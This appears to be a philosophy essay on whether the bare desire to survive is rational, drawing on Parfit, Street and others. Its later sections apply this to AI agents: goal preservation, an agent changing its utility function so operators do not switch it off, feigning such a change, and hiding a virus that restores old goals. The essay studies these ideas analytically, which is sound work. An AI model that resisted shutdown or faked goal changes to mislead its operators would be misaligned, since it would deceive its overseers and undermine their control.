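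The bare desire to survive doesn't depend on any belief about what survival will bring, but it may still depend on a belief about what survival *is*. Parfit says he cared less about his own future and his death after he stopped believing in the further fact, although the prospect of great pain would still have distressed him.

Other people might react differently. A woman who becomes a reductionist may say that she still wants to survive, whatever surviving turns out to be. Her old belief about survival was false, but her desire didn't depend on it, just as a man who wrongly thinks that water is an element won't become less thirsty when he is corrected.

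If someone who wants to survive can be copied, she has to say what she wants. She might want someone in 2080 to remember her life and carry on with her plans, or she might want this particular brain to still be alive then. Parfit imagines a machine that scans a traveller's body, destroys it and builds an exact replica on Mars. He thinks it may not be irrational to slightly prefer keeping one's own brain and body, just as one might want to keep one's actual wedding ring rather than an identical one. But he thinks it would be irrational to care a great deal, for instance by paying far more to go by spaceship.

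Parfit is saying here that an unbroken physical history isn't worth what the woman pays for the spaceship. A Humean can't accept this criticism, because she knows exactly what would happen on either journey and so has no false belief for Parfit to correct.

### Whether continuity is enough

The view Parfit calls the Extreme Claim is that if there is no further fact, we have no reason to be specially concerned about our own futures. Richard Swinburne, who believes in the further fact, says that without it we ought to be indifferent to whether we live or die, because continuity has no value in itself. According to the Moderate Claim, psychological continuity does give each of us a reason to care specially about our own future.

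Parfit once argued against Swinburne that without links of memory and intention nobody could plan or even think. He later decided this was a bad reply. Swinburne can agree that these links are very important to someone who will still exist, but deny that they are worth anything by themselves.

We might compare ourselves with parents, who have reason to care specially about their children without being identical to them. But a defender of the Extreme Claim will ask why a father should care now what happens to his daughter in ten years, since she too will only be continuous with the girl he loves today. Parfit concludes that both claims are defensible and says he knows of no argument that refutes either.

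Chappell thinks the Moderate Claim is easier to accept if the further fact is impossible, not just missing. A man who learns that there is no inheritance has lost something he might have had, but nobody is worse off for learning that there are no round squares. If nothing could ever have provided more than continuity does, it seems unreasonable to complain that continuity isn't enough. Chappell admits that this doesn't settle the matter, because looking forward to an experience might always presuppose something impossible. But he also notes that we would have to revise a great deal if nobody really lasted beyond the present moment, since shooting someone would then only prevent a new and very similar person from coming into existence.

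The Extreme Claim would be a serious criticism of the desire to survive. If it were true, a woman could still have reason to want happy people to be alive in 2080, but she would have no more reason to want to be one of them than to want a stranger to be. This is a problem for people who think an intrinsic concern needs something in its object to justify it, but not for Humeans, who think her reasons come from what she cares about.

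Even the Moderate Claim may weaken the case for wanting to live for ever. Parfit imagines people whose bodies never die, but whose memories, characters and plans carry over for only about five hundred years. If one of them looks ahead a thousand years, she will find somebody who is continuous with her but hardly connected to her. Parfit thinks it can't be irrational for her to care less about that person. Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, emphasises that Parfit isn't saying she *must* care less. But if she wants this continuity to go on indefinitely, she will be making sacrifices for people who remember her no better than strangers do.

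### Caring about ourselves without a further fact

In "Human Concerns without Superlative Selves", a chapter of the essay collection *Reading Parfit*, Mark Johnston argues that reductionism does much less damage than this. A superlative self would be something like the deep further fact that Parfit denies, and Johnston doesn't think our concern for ourselves ever depended on one. We care about ourselves, our friends and our families as particular people, and we did so long before we had any theory of what people are.

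Johnston also attacks the inference that if identity just consists in other facts, only those other facts can matter. Suppose being in pain just consists in certain particles moving in someone's brain. None of those movements matters on its own, but the pain does.

This is a good reply to the inference, but the division argument doesn't depend on that inference. It compares two operations in which the patient has the same relation to a survivor, and it is hard to see how adding a second survivor could ruin everything. Johnston can answer that division is a strange case in which it is reasonable to extend our usual self-concern to both survivors, and that this doesn't make identity unimportant in ordinary life. He and Parfit could then give the same advice to a patient about to divide.

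Johnston seems right about most people who want to go on living, since few of them have ever thought about further facts. His defence is less convincing for a woman who tells us that her desire depends on such a fact, by saying that an exact replica would be no use to her because it would lack her soul.

Johnston's later views are more radical. According to the *Review of Mark Johnston, Surviving Death*, he denies in that book that selves exist and thinks that we might survive as our own clones or as both of the people who result from a division. He also thinks that extremely good people literally live on in the rest of humanity. If he is right, someone could satisfy a desire to survive by becoming much kinder, though most people who want to survive are hoping for something else.

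Susan Wolf defends our concern for persons on practical grounds in "Self-Interest and Interest in Selves" (1986). She thinks we should decide what to care about by asking what makes our lives better, and that metaphysics can't settle this. If a father loved his small daughter only to the extent that her psychology would carry over into later life, he would have little reason to save for the woman she will be at forty. Caring about whole people lets us bring up children, keep old friends and make lifelong promises.

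Anomaly objects that Wolf overstates Parfit's view. Wolf takes him to say that we *should* care about people only as far as these psychological connections hold, when he says that we *may* care less as they weaken. Her argument also seems to supply what Parfit would call a state-given reason. It shows that caring about persons is good for us, not that identity is worth caring about. Wolf could reply that once we know which concerns make for good lives, no further question remains. But she has defended only the concern that goes with raising children and keeping friends, so someone who wanted to exist in an endless sleep would need another argument.

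### What an agent has to assume

Korsgaard argues that acting requires people to think of themselves as lasting through time. In a paper that Anomaly criticises, she grants that there may be no deep sense in which she is the person who will have her body in the future. But careers, friendships and even simple plans take time, so anyone who chooses them must identify with the person who will carry them out. She thinks we can legitimately view ourselves either as objects of scientific study or as agents, and that we are unified when we view ourselves as agents.

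Anomaly replies that most projects don't last a lifetime. A woman who spends three years building a boat has to think of herself as the same agent until she launches it, but nothing follows from this about her relation to herself at eighty. He also asks how both views could be true. From one standpoint, Picasso at seventy-five would be the same person as Picasso at twenty-five, and from the other he would be a different person. If truth depends on standpoint, nobody can say what Picasso was really like. If Korsgaard means only that it is useful to think of oneself as unified, Parfit's theory could still be correct.

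In another chapter of *Reading Parfit*, Simon Blackburn claims that when we deliberate, we can't help treating our identity as all or nothing. Anomaly's counterexample is a man with Alzheimer's disease, who may plan for someone he expects to be only partly himself. Even if we couldn't help thinking in Blackburn's way, we might be wrong. Practical reasoning depends on beliefs about how things are. Someone choosing between an aeroplane and Parfit's scanning machine needs to know whether the machine would kill her, just as someone choosing a train to Brooklyn needs to know where the trains go.

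Anomaly's objections seem right to me as far as Parfit's metaphysics is concerned, but Korsgaard has a point about agency that survives them.

A person who starts building a boat has to expect that someone with her plans will be there to finish it. That gives her only an instrumental reason to want to survive until the launch, and a replica who inherited her plans could finish the boat just as well.

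### A program copied at noon

Software is routinely copied, whereas copying a person is only a thought experiment. Suppose a program has spent the morning sorting a library's old letters. It consists of its parameters, which are numbers set by training that determine how it responds to what it reads, and its notes on the work so far. At noon an operator copies all of this onto a second machine. The two copies work on different boxes of letters until one o'clock, when the operator erases the copy on the first machine. If the program wanted to go on existing for its own sake, what it wanted to preserve determines which of these events, if any, it should have minded.

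If the program wanted identity, and identity requires a single successor, it lost what it wanted at noon, when copying gave it two successors. It should have given something up to prevent the copying, even though copying took nothing from it. On Lewis's account, however, there were two programs all along, and one ended at one o'clock.

A program that wanted psychological continuity, or whatever corresponds to it in software, would have welcomed the copy as a safeguard. By one o'clock it stood to lose only an hour of notes. Parfit compares this to taking a sleeping pill that erases memories of the last half-hour before sleep. He once found a letter to himself under his razor that he had written during such a half-hour and forgotten. The program could lose even less by sending its notes to the second machine at five to one. Parfit grants that a long overlap would matter more. If the copies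 had worked apart for forty years, the survivor would be a poor substitute for the one the operator erased.

David Velleman, in *Persons in Prospect*, thinks that even a short overlap matters. A memory lets someone think of an earlier person as "I" because it carries information from that person's experience. After noon, neither copy receives such information from the other. They are alike only because they share a past, so the copy facing erasure has no successor that will remember its last hour from the inside. This explains why it is so hard to take comfort in a replica who already exists. But the same reasoning seems to apply equally to the half-hour before the sleeping pill works, which few people would dread as a kind of death. And if the second machine can absorb the notes as its own memories, Velleman's objection is much weaker.

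Suppose that the program wanted *this running process* to continue. It would have been indifferent to the copying, and at one o'clock the survival of the other copy would not comfort the copy on the first machine. Two copies that agreed about everything at noon would each want the operator to erase the other. If any interruption ends a process, the program should also dread being paused. Thomas Nagel described beings of this kind, "day-persons", for whom falling asleep is death.

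If a being wants to preserve its stored parameters, the erasure would hardly matter, since the second machine has the same ones. A copy on a disc in a locked drawer would also satisfy this desire, even if nobody ever ran the program again. That outcome is close to the endless dreamless sleep, and it is just as hard to say what makes it worth wanting.

Just after noon, the two processes differ only in which machine they are on. A strong preference for one of them looks as arbitrary, in Parfit's sense, as a preference about Tuesdays, though a slight preference might be like wanting to keep the original wedding ring. The process could object that it prefers itself because it is *this* one, and that people favour their own futures in the same way. If being this one is no reason for the preference, the critic may have to accept the Extreme Claim about people too. A defender of the Moderate Claim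 can answer that people share memories and plans with their future selves, and that at noon the process has just as much in common with both of its successors.

Choosing between continuity and stored parameters isn't arbitrary in this way, because the two differ. Only continuity preserves what the program has recently learned and what it was about to do next. Whether that difference is worth caring about is a question of value, which Humeans will leave to the program's own desires. But those desires may not contain an answer. A designer who had only told the program to keep itself in existence would not have specified which of the two to keep, and a language model that says it wants to continue may not have settled this either.

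## Whether the origin of the desire discredits it

People's wish to go on living probably owes much to natural selection, and a language model that says it wants to continue may have picked up the idea from people. It is hard to see how either process could have depended on whether survival is worth wanting. A debunking argument uses facts like these about an attitude's origin to conclude that we have no reason to trust it.

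### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, directs an argument of this kind at realists. By realists she means people who think that some things are valuable whatever anyone wants, approves of or would come to value on reflection. Parfit's claim that agony is worth avoiding, even for a man who doesn't care about it, is realist in this sense. Her argument runs as follows:

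1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value.
2. A realist has to say either that this influence had some relation to the truth about value or that it had none.
3. If it had none, most of our judgements about value are probably wrong.
4. If it had some, selection must have favoured our ancestors for grasping truths about value.
5. Science has a better explanation of what we value, and it doesn't mention such truths.
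6. So we should either think that most of our values are wrong, which is hard to believe, or give up realism.

Street's first example of a judgement influenced by selection is that we have a reason to do whatever would promote our survival. Creatures that judged the opposite would run off cliffs and seek out predators, and would leave few descendants. On her account, our ancestors inherited basic tendencies to feel that certain actions were called for, as chimpanzees still seem to. These tendencies later influenced what people judged, but she doesn't think anyone inherits the judgements themselves. If we had evolved more like the social insects, she suggests, we might think our own survival good only insofar as it was useful to the community.

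This judgement leaves open whether survival matters for its own sake or only as a means, and selection would hardly have favoured one view over the other. A woman who ran from a bear because she wanted to see her children again was as likely to escape as one who wanted to exist for its own sake. Selection also could not have favoured a wish for endless dreamless sleep, since the sleepers would have had no more children. That wish, in anyone who has it, is probably a by-product of desires that kept our ancestors alive and awake.

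A realist who denies any relation between selection and value has to hope that the values selection influenced happen to be correct. Street compares him to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer his boat. He may reply that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. Street answers that reflection only tests some values against others. A woman who wonders whether survival is worth wanting will think about her love for her children and her dread of pain, which selection also influenced.

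The realist could say instead that selection favoured people who grasped the truth about value. Parfit suggested to Street that evolution may have selected us for our ability to respond to reasons, as it selected cheetahs for their speed. Street treats this "tracking account" as a scientific hypothesis and thinks it is a weak one. An animal that notices a predator has a better chance of not being eaten. It is much less clear what an animal already trying to survive would gain by noticing that survival is valuable.

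Street prefers the "adaptive link account", on which ancestors who valued their lives took more care of themselves, so more of them lived to have children. This would have happened even if survival were worth nothing. The same account explains tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than one's own group. A realist can hardly say that selection favoured that tendency because it was correct. Street admits that her evolutionary claims are speculative, but the one about survival must be among the safest.

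She doesn't conclude that we should stop valuing things. If what is valuable depends on what we value, it is no coincidence that our values are often correct. She gives the example of Ann, whose good is whatever she would want herself to want if fully informed. If that includes a long life, a long life is good for Ann, however she came to care about it. If her attitudes changed enough, a long life would no longer be good for her.

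On the version of this view that Street uses as an illustration, Ann can still be wrong about a particular value, because it might not survive scrutiny in light of everything else she values. But learning about evolution gives her no new reason to stop wanting a long life. Street thinks we should change our theory of value instead.

### Self-interest and the badness of suffering

The utilitarians de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, use evolution more selectively. Sidgwick could not decide between rational egoism, on which each person should promote only her own good, and universal benevolence, on which one person's good matters no more than another's. They argue that evolution explains our attachment to our own interests but not the belief in universal benevolence, since people who act on that belief will sometimes sacrifice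 themselves for strangers. According to Jaquet (2018), in *Evolution and utilitarianism*, they think we grasp universal benevolence by reason, as we grasp truths in mathematics. They conclude that we should accept universal benevolence over rational egoism.

If they are right, the desire to survive is only partly discredited. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, points out that universal benevolence gives each of us a reason to promote our own good, because our good counts too. Evolution could at most discredit the *priority* we give ourselves. If surviving is good for a woman, she still has a reason to want it, but no more reason than a stranger has to want it for her. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, an article named after theirs, contrasts the stability of utilitarian reasons with egoism, which becomes vulnerable once we examine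 both its evolutionary origins and its assumptions about personal identity.

Kahane then presents de Lazari-Radek and Singer with a dilemma. Universal benevolence cannot guide action unless we know what is good for people, and evolution explains our beliefs about that at least as well as it explains egoism. The belief that pain is bad is the easiest to explain. Self-concern also needs some view of what is good for us to affect behaviour, so selection must have favoured it together with beliefs about pain, pleasure and death. Either evolution discredits the conviction that suffering is bad along with self-concern, or we can defend that conviction and egoists can defend theirs in the same way.

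Kahane stresses that debunking a belief doesn't show that it is false. Suppose the members of a cult discover that they admire their leader only because someone brainwashed them. He might still be great, but they no longer have any reason to think so. Similarly, pain might still be bad. But a utilitarian who had lost every reason to think so would have to look for less familiar goods that evolution can't explain, such as the ascetic contemplation of deep philosophical truths.

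In a later reply that Jaquet quotes, de Lazari-Radek and Singer say that the feeling of pain is enough to make people avoid it, so believing that pain is bad gave no further advantage. One could say the same about survival, since hunger and fear keep people alive whether or not they think life valuable. Jaquet objects that most people also feel disgust at incest, yet de Lazari-Radek and Singer want to debunk the belief that incest is wrong. He adds that selection could have given us a dislike of pain, and that the belief that pain is bad could then have grown out of this dislike whether or not it was true.

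Singer and de Lazari-Radek might say that reason confirms that pain is bad, whatever influence evolution had on that belief. Kahane replies that Sidgwick found rational egoism just as plausible on reflection. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016), Singer and de Lazari-Radek returned to the question of whether egoism is easier to debunk than universal benevolence. Unless they can show that it is, reason supports both.

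Another reply assumes that pain is bad. If it is, selection led us to a true belief by making us avoid injuries, even though the belief was not selected for being true. Parfit thought that some such assumption was unavoidable, though it may look like cheating. In *On What Matters* he imagines a despot who demands proof that a clock is right but forbids any assumption about what time it is. Nobody could meet this demand, but that would not show that the clock was wrong.

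This reply works much better for pain than for survival. Almost everyone is more confident that agony is bad than they are of any argument to the contrary. Few people are as confident that bare existence is worth having, and Nagel and Raz disagree about whether even an empty afternoon is. Assuming from the start that existence is good begs the question against the critic.

A defender of the belief about pain could also say that we know how bad pain is because we feel it. Kahane doubts this, because knowing what pain is like may not be the same as knowing that it is bad. But even if the defence succeeds, it doesn't apply to the endless sleep, in which we feel nothing.

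Jaquet proposes the most promising response still open to de Lazari-Radek and Singer. They could hold that impartiality is an objective truth but that each person's good depends on her attitudes. Pain would then be bad for us because we dislike it, and evolution would explain only why we dislike it. Street's discussion of pain gives this some support, since some patients report after surgery or certain drugs that they feel the same sensation but no longer mind it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would have to give up the view that anything is good or bad for people independently of their attitudes. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, surviving would be good for a person just because she wanted it, and impartial morality would give weight to that good.

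### What there is to debunk

The woman who would pay for the endless sleep may believe that such an existence is worth having. If she believes this only because of tendencies that would have led her to believe it whether or not it was true, she has lost her justification. But she may simply want to exist, without having any such belief. A desire isn't true or false, so a debunking argument can't undermine it in this way. A Humean who wants to go on living can therefore accept everything Street says about evolution and still want to live.

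The argument would apply to the desire if wanting something involved taking it to be good, as some philosophers think. Jaquet mentions this view but sets it aside, and Humeans reject it.

The evolutionary argument is a bigger problem for someone who holds a substantive view. If Nagel thinks that experience is worth having in itself, he has to explain why this is more than what an evolved animal would be bound to think. But a critic who says that existence is worthless without good experiences faces the same problem, because selection also influenced the convictions about pleasure and pain that she relies on. If the argument debunks both sides, neither knows whether existence is worth wanting, so the argument gives nobody a ground for criticising the desire.

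A critic who discredits the desire to survive by its evolutionary origin would also undermine Parfit's example against Hume, the man who is indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays. The example depends on readers trusting their conviction that agony is worth avoiding on a Tuesday, and hardly any conviction has a clearer evolutionary explanation. The critic therefore can't use Parfit's argument to show that desires are open to criticism and then use Street's evolutionary argument to criticise the desire to survive. Street's own position is consistent, since she also defends the man in Parfit's example.

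### Attitudes to death and "existence bias"

A narrower argument might question only our attitudes to death. Vinding argues in *Darwinian Intuitions and the Moral Status of Death* that these attitudes depend on the kind of animal we are. In some species the female eats the male when they mate, and in others the young eat their mother, sometimes while she is still alive. He doubts that these mothers see such a death as a human mother would. In many more species, including some cats, birds and primates, parents eat their offspring.

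Nobody knows what attitude these animals have toward dying, if any. And different attitudes are evidence of a mistake only if all species ought to share one attitude, which a Humean can deny.

Vinding has a better argument, which compares death with sleep. Death and dreamless sleep both reduce the time someone spends conscious, yet we wish our friends a good night's sleep and dread their deaths. He thinks we react differently because a rested friend can do more for the group, while a dead one can do nothing. He concludes that people greatly overestimate how bad death is in itself, though he thinks its consequences usually make it bad. He hesitates to draw strong conclusions from evolution alone.

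A woman who sleeps eight hours a night and dies at eighty has been asleep for nearly twenty-seven years. Suppose another woman never needs sleep and fits the same waking life into a little over fifty-three years. Many people would think neither was better off. Someone with the bare desire to survive would rather be the first woman, for the sake of the years asleep. This comparison makes Vinding's conclusion more plausible, but we could have made the comparison without knowing anything about evolution.

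The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) says in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* that our deepest cognitive bias is "existence bias". He says people will do almost anything to prolong their lives, and make this their default goal when uncertain, even when it isn't rational. He imagines a benevolent superintelligence that lacks this bias and understands us better than we understand ourselves. It finds that conscious creatures suffer far more than they realise and that no being can suffer from not existing, and concludes that it would be best for future self-conscious beings never to exist.

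Metzinger says this is a thought experiment, not a prediction, and that a fully rational superintelligence would have no problem ending its own existence if it saw good reasons to, or no positive reasons to continue. But whether it has a positive reason to continue depends on what it wants. If it wanted to exist for its own sake, a Humean would say it had one. Metzinger has imagined a machine without that desire, so its readiness to stop doesn't show that the desire is irrational.

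It is also unclear what makes existence bias a bias. Metzinger denies that there are facts about what is valuable, so he can't mean that people are wrong about the value of existing. His machine tries to make our own values consistent, and finds that we care more about preventing suffering than we had noticed. The fault is then a conflict between our desires, and Hume's followers have always been willing to criticise such conflicts. Someone who wanted to survive more than she wanted to avoid suffering would not have this conflict. In the German version of the essay, Metzinger (2017) writes of a "survival drive", which is a better name because the desire need not involve any error.

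In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor argues that the machine's verdict would depend on how its designers told it to work out our values. If it inferred them from our choices, it would never find that we were biased, because whatever we chose would count as what we valued. If it asked what more consistent and better-informed versions of us would want, the designers would have to decide how to resolve our inconsistencies. Gloor thinks Metzinger's idea has merit, but he asks whether we would let a machine treat our preference for existing as a bias or would refuse from the start to question it.

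### Selection, imitation and reward

A desire to survive could come from other sources. Street says one could construct a similar dilemma for any cause that has extensively influenced our values, as long as science could explain that influence without mentioning truths about value.

Developers usually begin training a language model by having it predict human writing. People often write about fearing death and hoping to live longer, so the model will learn to write about that too, whether or not the writers were right. It will also learn what Buddhists, Stoics and Hume wrote, so it may inherit their doubts along with the wish to survive. But if the model's output includes the claim that survival is worth wanting, this is not independent evidence for the claim, because the model learned from people who had already made it.

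Developers may then reward a system for completing tasks, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. A system that keeps itself running may complete more tasks, so training could strengthen a tendency to keep running that no developer intended. The tendency might outlast its usefulness, like the wish to turn on taps in someone who isn't thirsty. Experiments on trained models can help show whether something like this happens. If it does, the process resembles natural selection, because it favours staying in existence for its results rather than its worth.

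Reward can sometimes lead a system to the truth. If a developer rewards only correct sums, the system may learn to add correctly, and it then gives its answers partly because they are correct. To train a desire to survive in the same way, the developer would already have to know whether survival was worth wanting.

Whether a desire is inborn or copied matters more on an informed-desire view. If language models have desires at all, a wish to survive copied from human writing looks like the borrowed desires Brandt distrusted. He would find it more doubtful than an inborn wish, though Street's dilemma applies equally to both.

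### Learning that someone implanted the desire

Suppose a woman discovers that a year ago surgeons implanted her wish to go on existing. If she had taken the strength of the wish as a sign that existing was valuable, she should stop doing so. If she also hates the thought of other people controlling what she wants, or learns that the surgeons work for a company that sells life extension, her wish may conflict with other things she cares about, and she then has a reason to get rid of it. If she doesn't mind any of this, a Humean can't give her a reason to get rid of the wish.

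The woman's wish can't be discredited just because its cause has nothing to do with its worth. Her dislike of manipulation and her wish to avoid pain have causes too. An agent built without any final concern for its own survival would owe its indifference to its designer, just as the woman owes her wish to the surgeons. If this kind of origin discredited her wish, it would equally discredit the agent's indifference.

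On a substantive view, an origin in design could even count in favour of a desire. A designer with good judgement might conclude after careful thought that conscious existence is worth having, and for that reason build an agent that wants it. The agent could then treat its desire as something like expert testimony that existence is worth having, although it would do better to ask the designer for her reasons. Most designers would probably have a different motive. A robot that wants to survive will avoid hazards such as stairs, which saves its owner the cost of replacing it, but this shows only that the desire is useful to the owner.

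Religious believers might say something similar about human beings. If a perfectly good God gave us our love of life, we have some reason to trust it. That would support wanting the kind of life God meant us to have, which seems unlikely to be an endless dreamless sleep.

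## Whether a rational agent would keep its own desire to survive

A woman who learns that surgeons implanted her wish to go on existing may be unable to get rid of it, but a software agent might be able to delete such a wish from its own code. Whether a rational agent would do this depends on how it compares a future with the wish to one without it. Writers on artificial intelligence usually assume that it judges both futures by the desires it has when it chooses.

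### Judging a change by present desires

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argues that almost every self-improving system would protect its utility function, a rule that scores each possible outcome by how desirable it is. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist who wants to give it the goal of burning them. If the agent agreed, it would spend its future destroying what it now loves, so it has a good reason to refuse.

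Bostrom argues more generally that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, which gives it an instrumental reason to stop anyone, including itself, from changing them. The argument applies only to final goals, because a sensible agent regularly drops subgoals as it learns more.

If an agent stopped wanting to survive, it would take fewer precautions and would probably not last as long. So an agent that wants to survive as an end in itself usually has a reason to keep that desire. An agent that catalogues stars and doesn't value its survival as an end in itself would refuse to acquire the desire, since it would then spend less time on the stars.

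Bostrom allows several exceptions. An agent may make keeping its word a final goal so that others will trust it. It may change its goals to please or frustrate people who care what those goals are. It may also have goals about its own goals, like a man who wishes he cared less about dying. Storing part of a utility function may also take more resources than that part is likely to be worth, so an agent might sensibly delete elaborate preferences about how to exist after the sun burns out.

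He also points out that people sometimes choose to change what they value. A couple who don't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake once it is born. They may want to experience being parents, or to become people who love someone in that way. In either case, they choose to acquire a new desire because of the desires they already have.

### Weighing survival against other aims

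Suppose an agent gives weight *w* to surviving and 1 − *w* to its other aims. If it keeps its desire to survive, it has a 0.9 chance of surviving, but it will put so much effort into backups and guards that it has only a 0.6 chance of achieving its other aims. If it removes the desire, it has a 0.7 chance of surviving and a 0.8 chance of achieving its other aims.

Keeping the desire therefore scores 0.9*w* + 0.6(1 − *w*), and removing it scores 0.7*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*). The two scores are equal when *w* is 0.5, so the agent keeps the desire only if *w* is at least 0.5. At *w* = 0.2, keeping it scores 0.66 and removing it scores 0.78. At *w* = 0.8, the scores are 0.84 and 0.72.

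So an agent can want survival for its own sake and still do better, by its own standards, if it stops wanting to survive. At *w* = 0.2, its chance of surviving falls by 20 percentage points and its chance of getting everything else it wants rises by 20 points, but the loss matters to it only a quarter as much as the gain. Hume's followers can accept this result, because they would be criticizing a conflict between the agent's desires.

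Even an agent that cares only about surviving could have reason to remove that desire. Suppose that people can switch the agent off and are nervous about machines that want to survive. If they can see that it has removed the desire, they relax. Its chance of surviving rises to 0.95, and its chance of achieving its other aims stays at 0.8.

| Weight on survival (*w*) | Keep the desire | Remove it | Remove it and reassure the operators |
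|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Removing the desire is now best at every weight, even when survival is all that the agent wants.

This assumes that the agent would still exist after the change. Bostrom suggests that keeping the same goals might be a key part of survival for software that can swap memories and bodies. If an agent's only goal is to survive, and having that goal makes it the agent it is, then deleting the goal would destroy it. The 0.95 would then be some other agent's chance of surviving. Deleting the goal would be less of a threat to an agent with many other aims and memories, because most of what links it to its future self would remain.

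### When wanting to survive makes survival less likely

Parfit discusses similar cases in *Reasons and Persons*. He calls a theory indirectly self-defeating if people who try to achieve the aims it gives them achieve those aims less well as a result. In one example, he imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and he promises the only other driver a large reward for taking him home. He never does what will be worse for him, so he won't pay once he is home. He is also a hopeless liar, so the driver sees that the promise is worthless and leaves him there.

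A man who cared less about his own interests would have got home. Parfit doesn't think this refutes the theory that each of us should do what is best for himself, since anyone who accepts the theory can try to become someone who keeps such promises. Similarly, an agent that removes its desire to survive in order to survive hasn't learned that survival isn't worth wanting. Its reason for removing the desire is what Parfit calls state-given, because it comes from the effects of having the desire.

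Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, develop this idea for artificial general intelligence. They imagine a machine that wants only to make paperclips. Its programmers fear it and may switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but realises that it would break the promise as soon as it no longer feared them, and that they probably know this. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off.

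They think an agent will want to make such a change only if it expects to do better by its old utility function. For that, it will usually have to care how others treat it, and others will have to be able to observe at least part of what it wants. An agent that quickly became the most powerful being in the universe would probably leave its utility function alone.

An agent that wants paperclips should choose whatever course of action leads to more of them, and Miller and colleagues argue that this may include changing the desire. They imagine a villain with a gun and a scanner that reads utility functions, who will shoot you unless you change yours. Behaving differently while keeping your old desires won't satisfy him, because he checks what you want.

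A referee raised a better objection in the published reviews of *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. Under updateless decision theory, an agent can sometimes act as it would have committed itself to act, without changing what it wants. In the desert case, such an agent would pay the reward after getting home, because it gets rescued only if it is the kind of agent that pays. For the same reason, an agent that wants only to survive might let its operators switch it off on request, if they would otherwise never have let it run. This seems to reduce the number of cases in which an agent must change its desires, though it wouldn't help against the villain with the scanner.

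An agent might also pretend to change. Miller and colleagues grant that a successful pretence would suit it better than a real change, because a real change will sometimes lead it to do things that are worse by its old standard. It could also make a real change but hide a virus near its code that would later restore the old desire. The changed agent would not want the old desire back, so it would have to spend resources looking for any virus it had left. Other agents will also realise that there might be a virus, and will trust it less.

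In their strangest example, the paperclip maker expects to meet enemies, so it makes itself hate green paperclips and lets everyone see this. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which gives it what it wanted before the change. An agent that wanted only to survive could likewise make itself hate existing, so that its enemies would keep it running. This could be a complete success by the standard the agent used when it made the change, but it would be hard to call the result good for the agent.

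A series of sensible changes can also leave an agent much worse off by its original standard. Suppose an agent that wants only to survive shifts half the weight it gives survival to its operators' projects, and this raises its chance of surviving from 0.9 to 0.95. The projects have a 0.5 chance of success. The operators later ask it to drop the rest of its desire to survive and do dangerous work, which would make their projects certain to succeed but leave it with a 0.5 chance of surviving. By its new standard, refusing scores 0.725 and accepting scores 0.75, so it accepts. Its chance of surviving has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5, though it chose both changes freely.

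Miller and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a paperclip maker ends up hating paperclips after two voluntary changes. They say that, to prevent this, it should have used the first change to also make itself unwilling to accept any later change that was worse by its original standard. The operators might find that less reassuring, since the desire that worried them would still determine which changes the agent accepts.

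None of this rules out a clever agent that wants to survive. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong claims only that highly intelligent agents could exist with almost any goal, which is compatible with their changing that goal later.

### Whether giving up a goal is a mistake

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) directly challenges the argument for protecting goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it when the goal goes unachieved, so the agent never fails to take the means to a goal it still has. Giving up the goal therefore isn't a failure of means-end rationality.

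In an example from the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a woman called Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She gives up this goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. Someone defending the paper's argument can say that Ronya hasn't failed at anything, because she no longer had the goal on Tuesday. The claim is only that means-end rationality doesn't forbid abandoning a goal, not that rational agents will abandon theirs.

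A critic in the same discussion imagines a woman called Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic says she is irrational at the time she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is choosing something that will prevent it.

The critic seems right about Marian but not about everyone. Parfit points out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. If I want to swim when the moon rises, I may want this only if I will still feel like swimming then. Ronya's desire for cake is plausibly conditional in this way, so she loses nothing by giving it up. But Marian may want a blue wall whether or not she will care about it tomorrow.

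If a woman wants to be alive in 2080 only on the condition that she will still want to be alive then, she could take a pill that removed this desire without giving up anything she wants. But someone with the bare desire to survive wants to exist whatever her existence is like, presumably even if she no longer cares whether she does. If the pill would make her less careful and so shorten her life, she has a reason now to refuse it.

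An agent could avoid this conclusion by judging each future by the desires it would have in that future. An agent that uses its present standard *V*₀ maximises the expected sum of *V*₀(*s*ₜ), where *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*. The second kind of agent maximises the expected sum of *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ), where *V*ₜ is its standard at that time. Commenters point out that this second agent would want to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve. For example, it would exchange its desire to survive for a desire that two and two make four. Few people would call that a sensible way to choose desires, and such an agent would be useless to a designer who needed the catalogue finished.

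### How reflection could strengthen the desire

Changes in desire need not weaken the wish to survive. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill observed that money is worth only what it will buy, yet many people come to want it for itself, and some want to possess it more than they want to use it. Mill explained that people come to associate money with the other things they wanted that it has so often brought them. People seem even more likely to come to want survival for itself, because almost every plan a person makes requires her to be alive.

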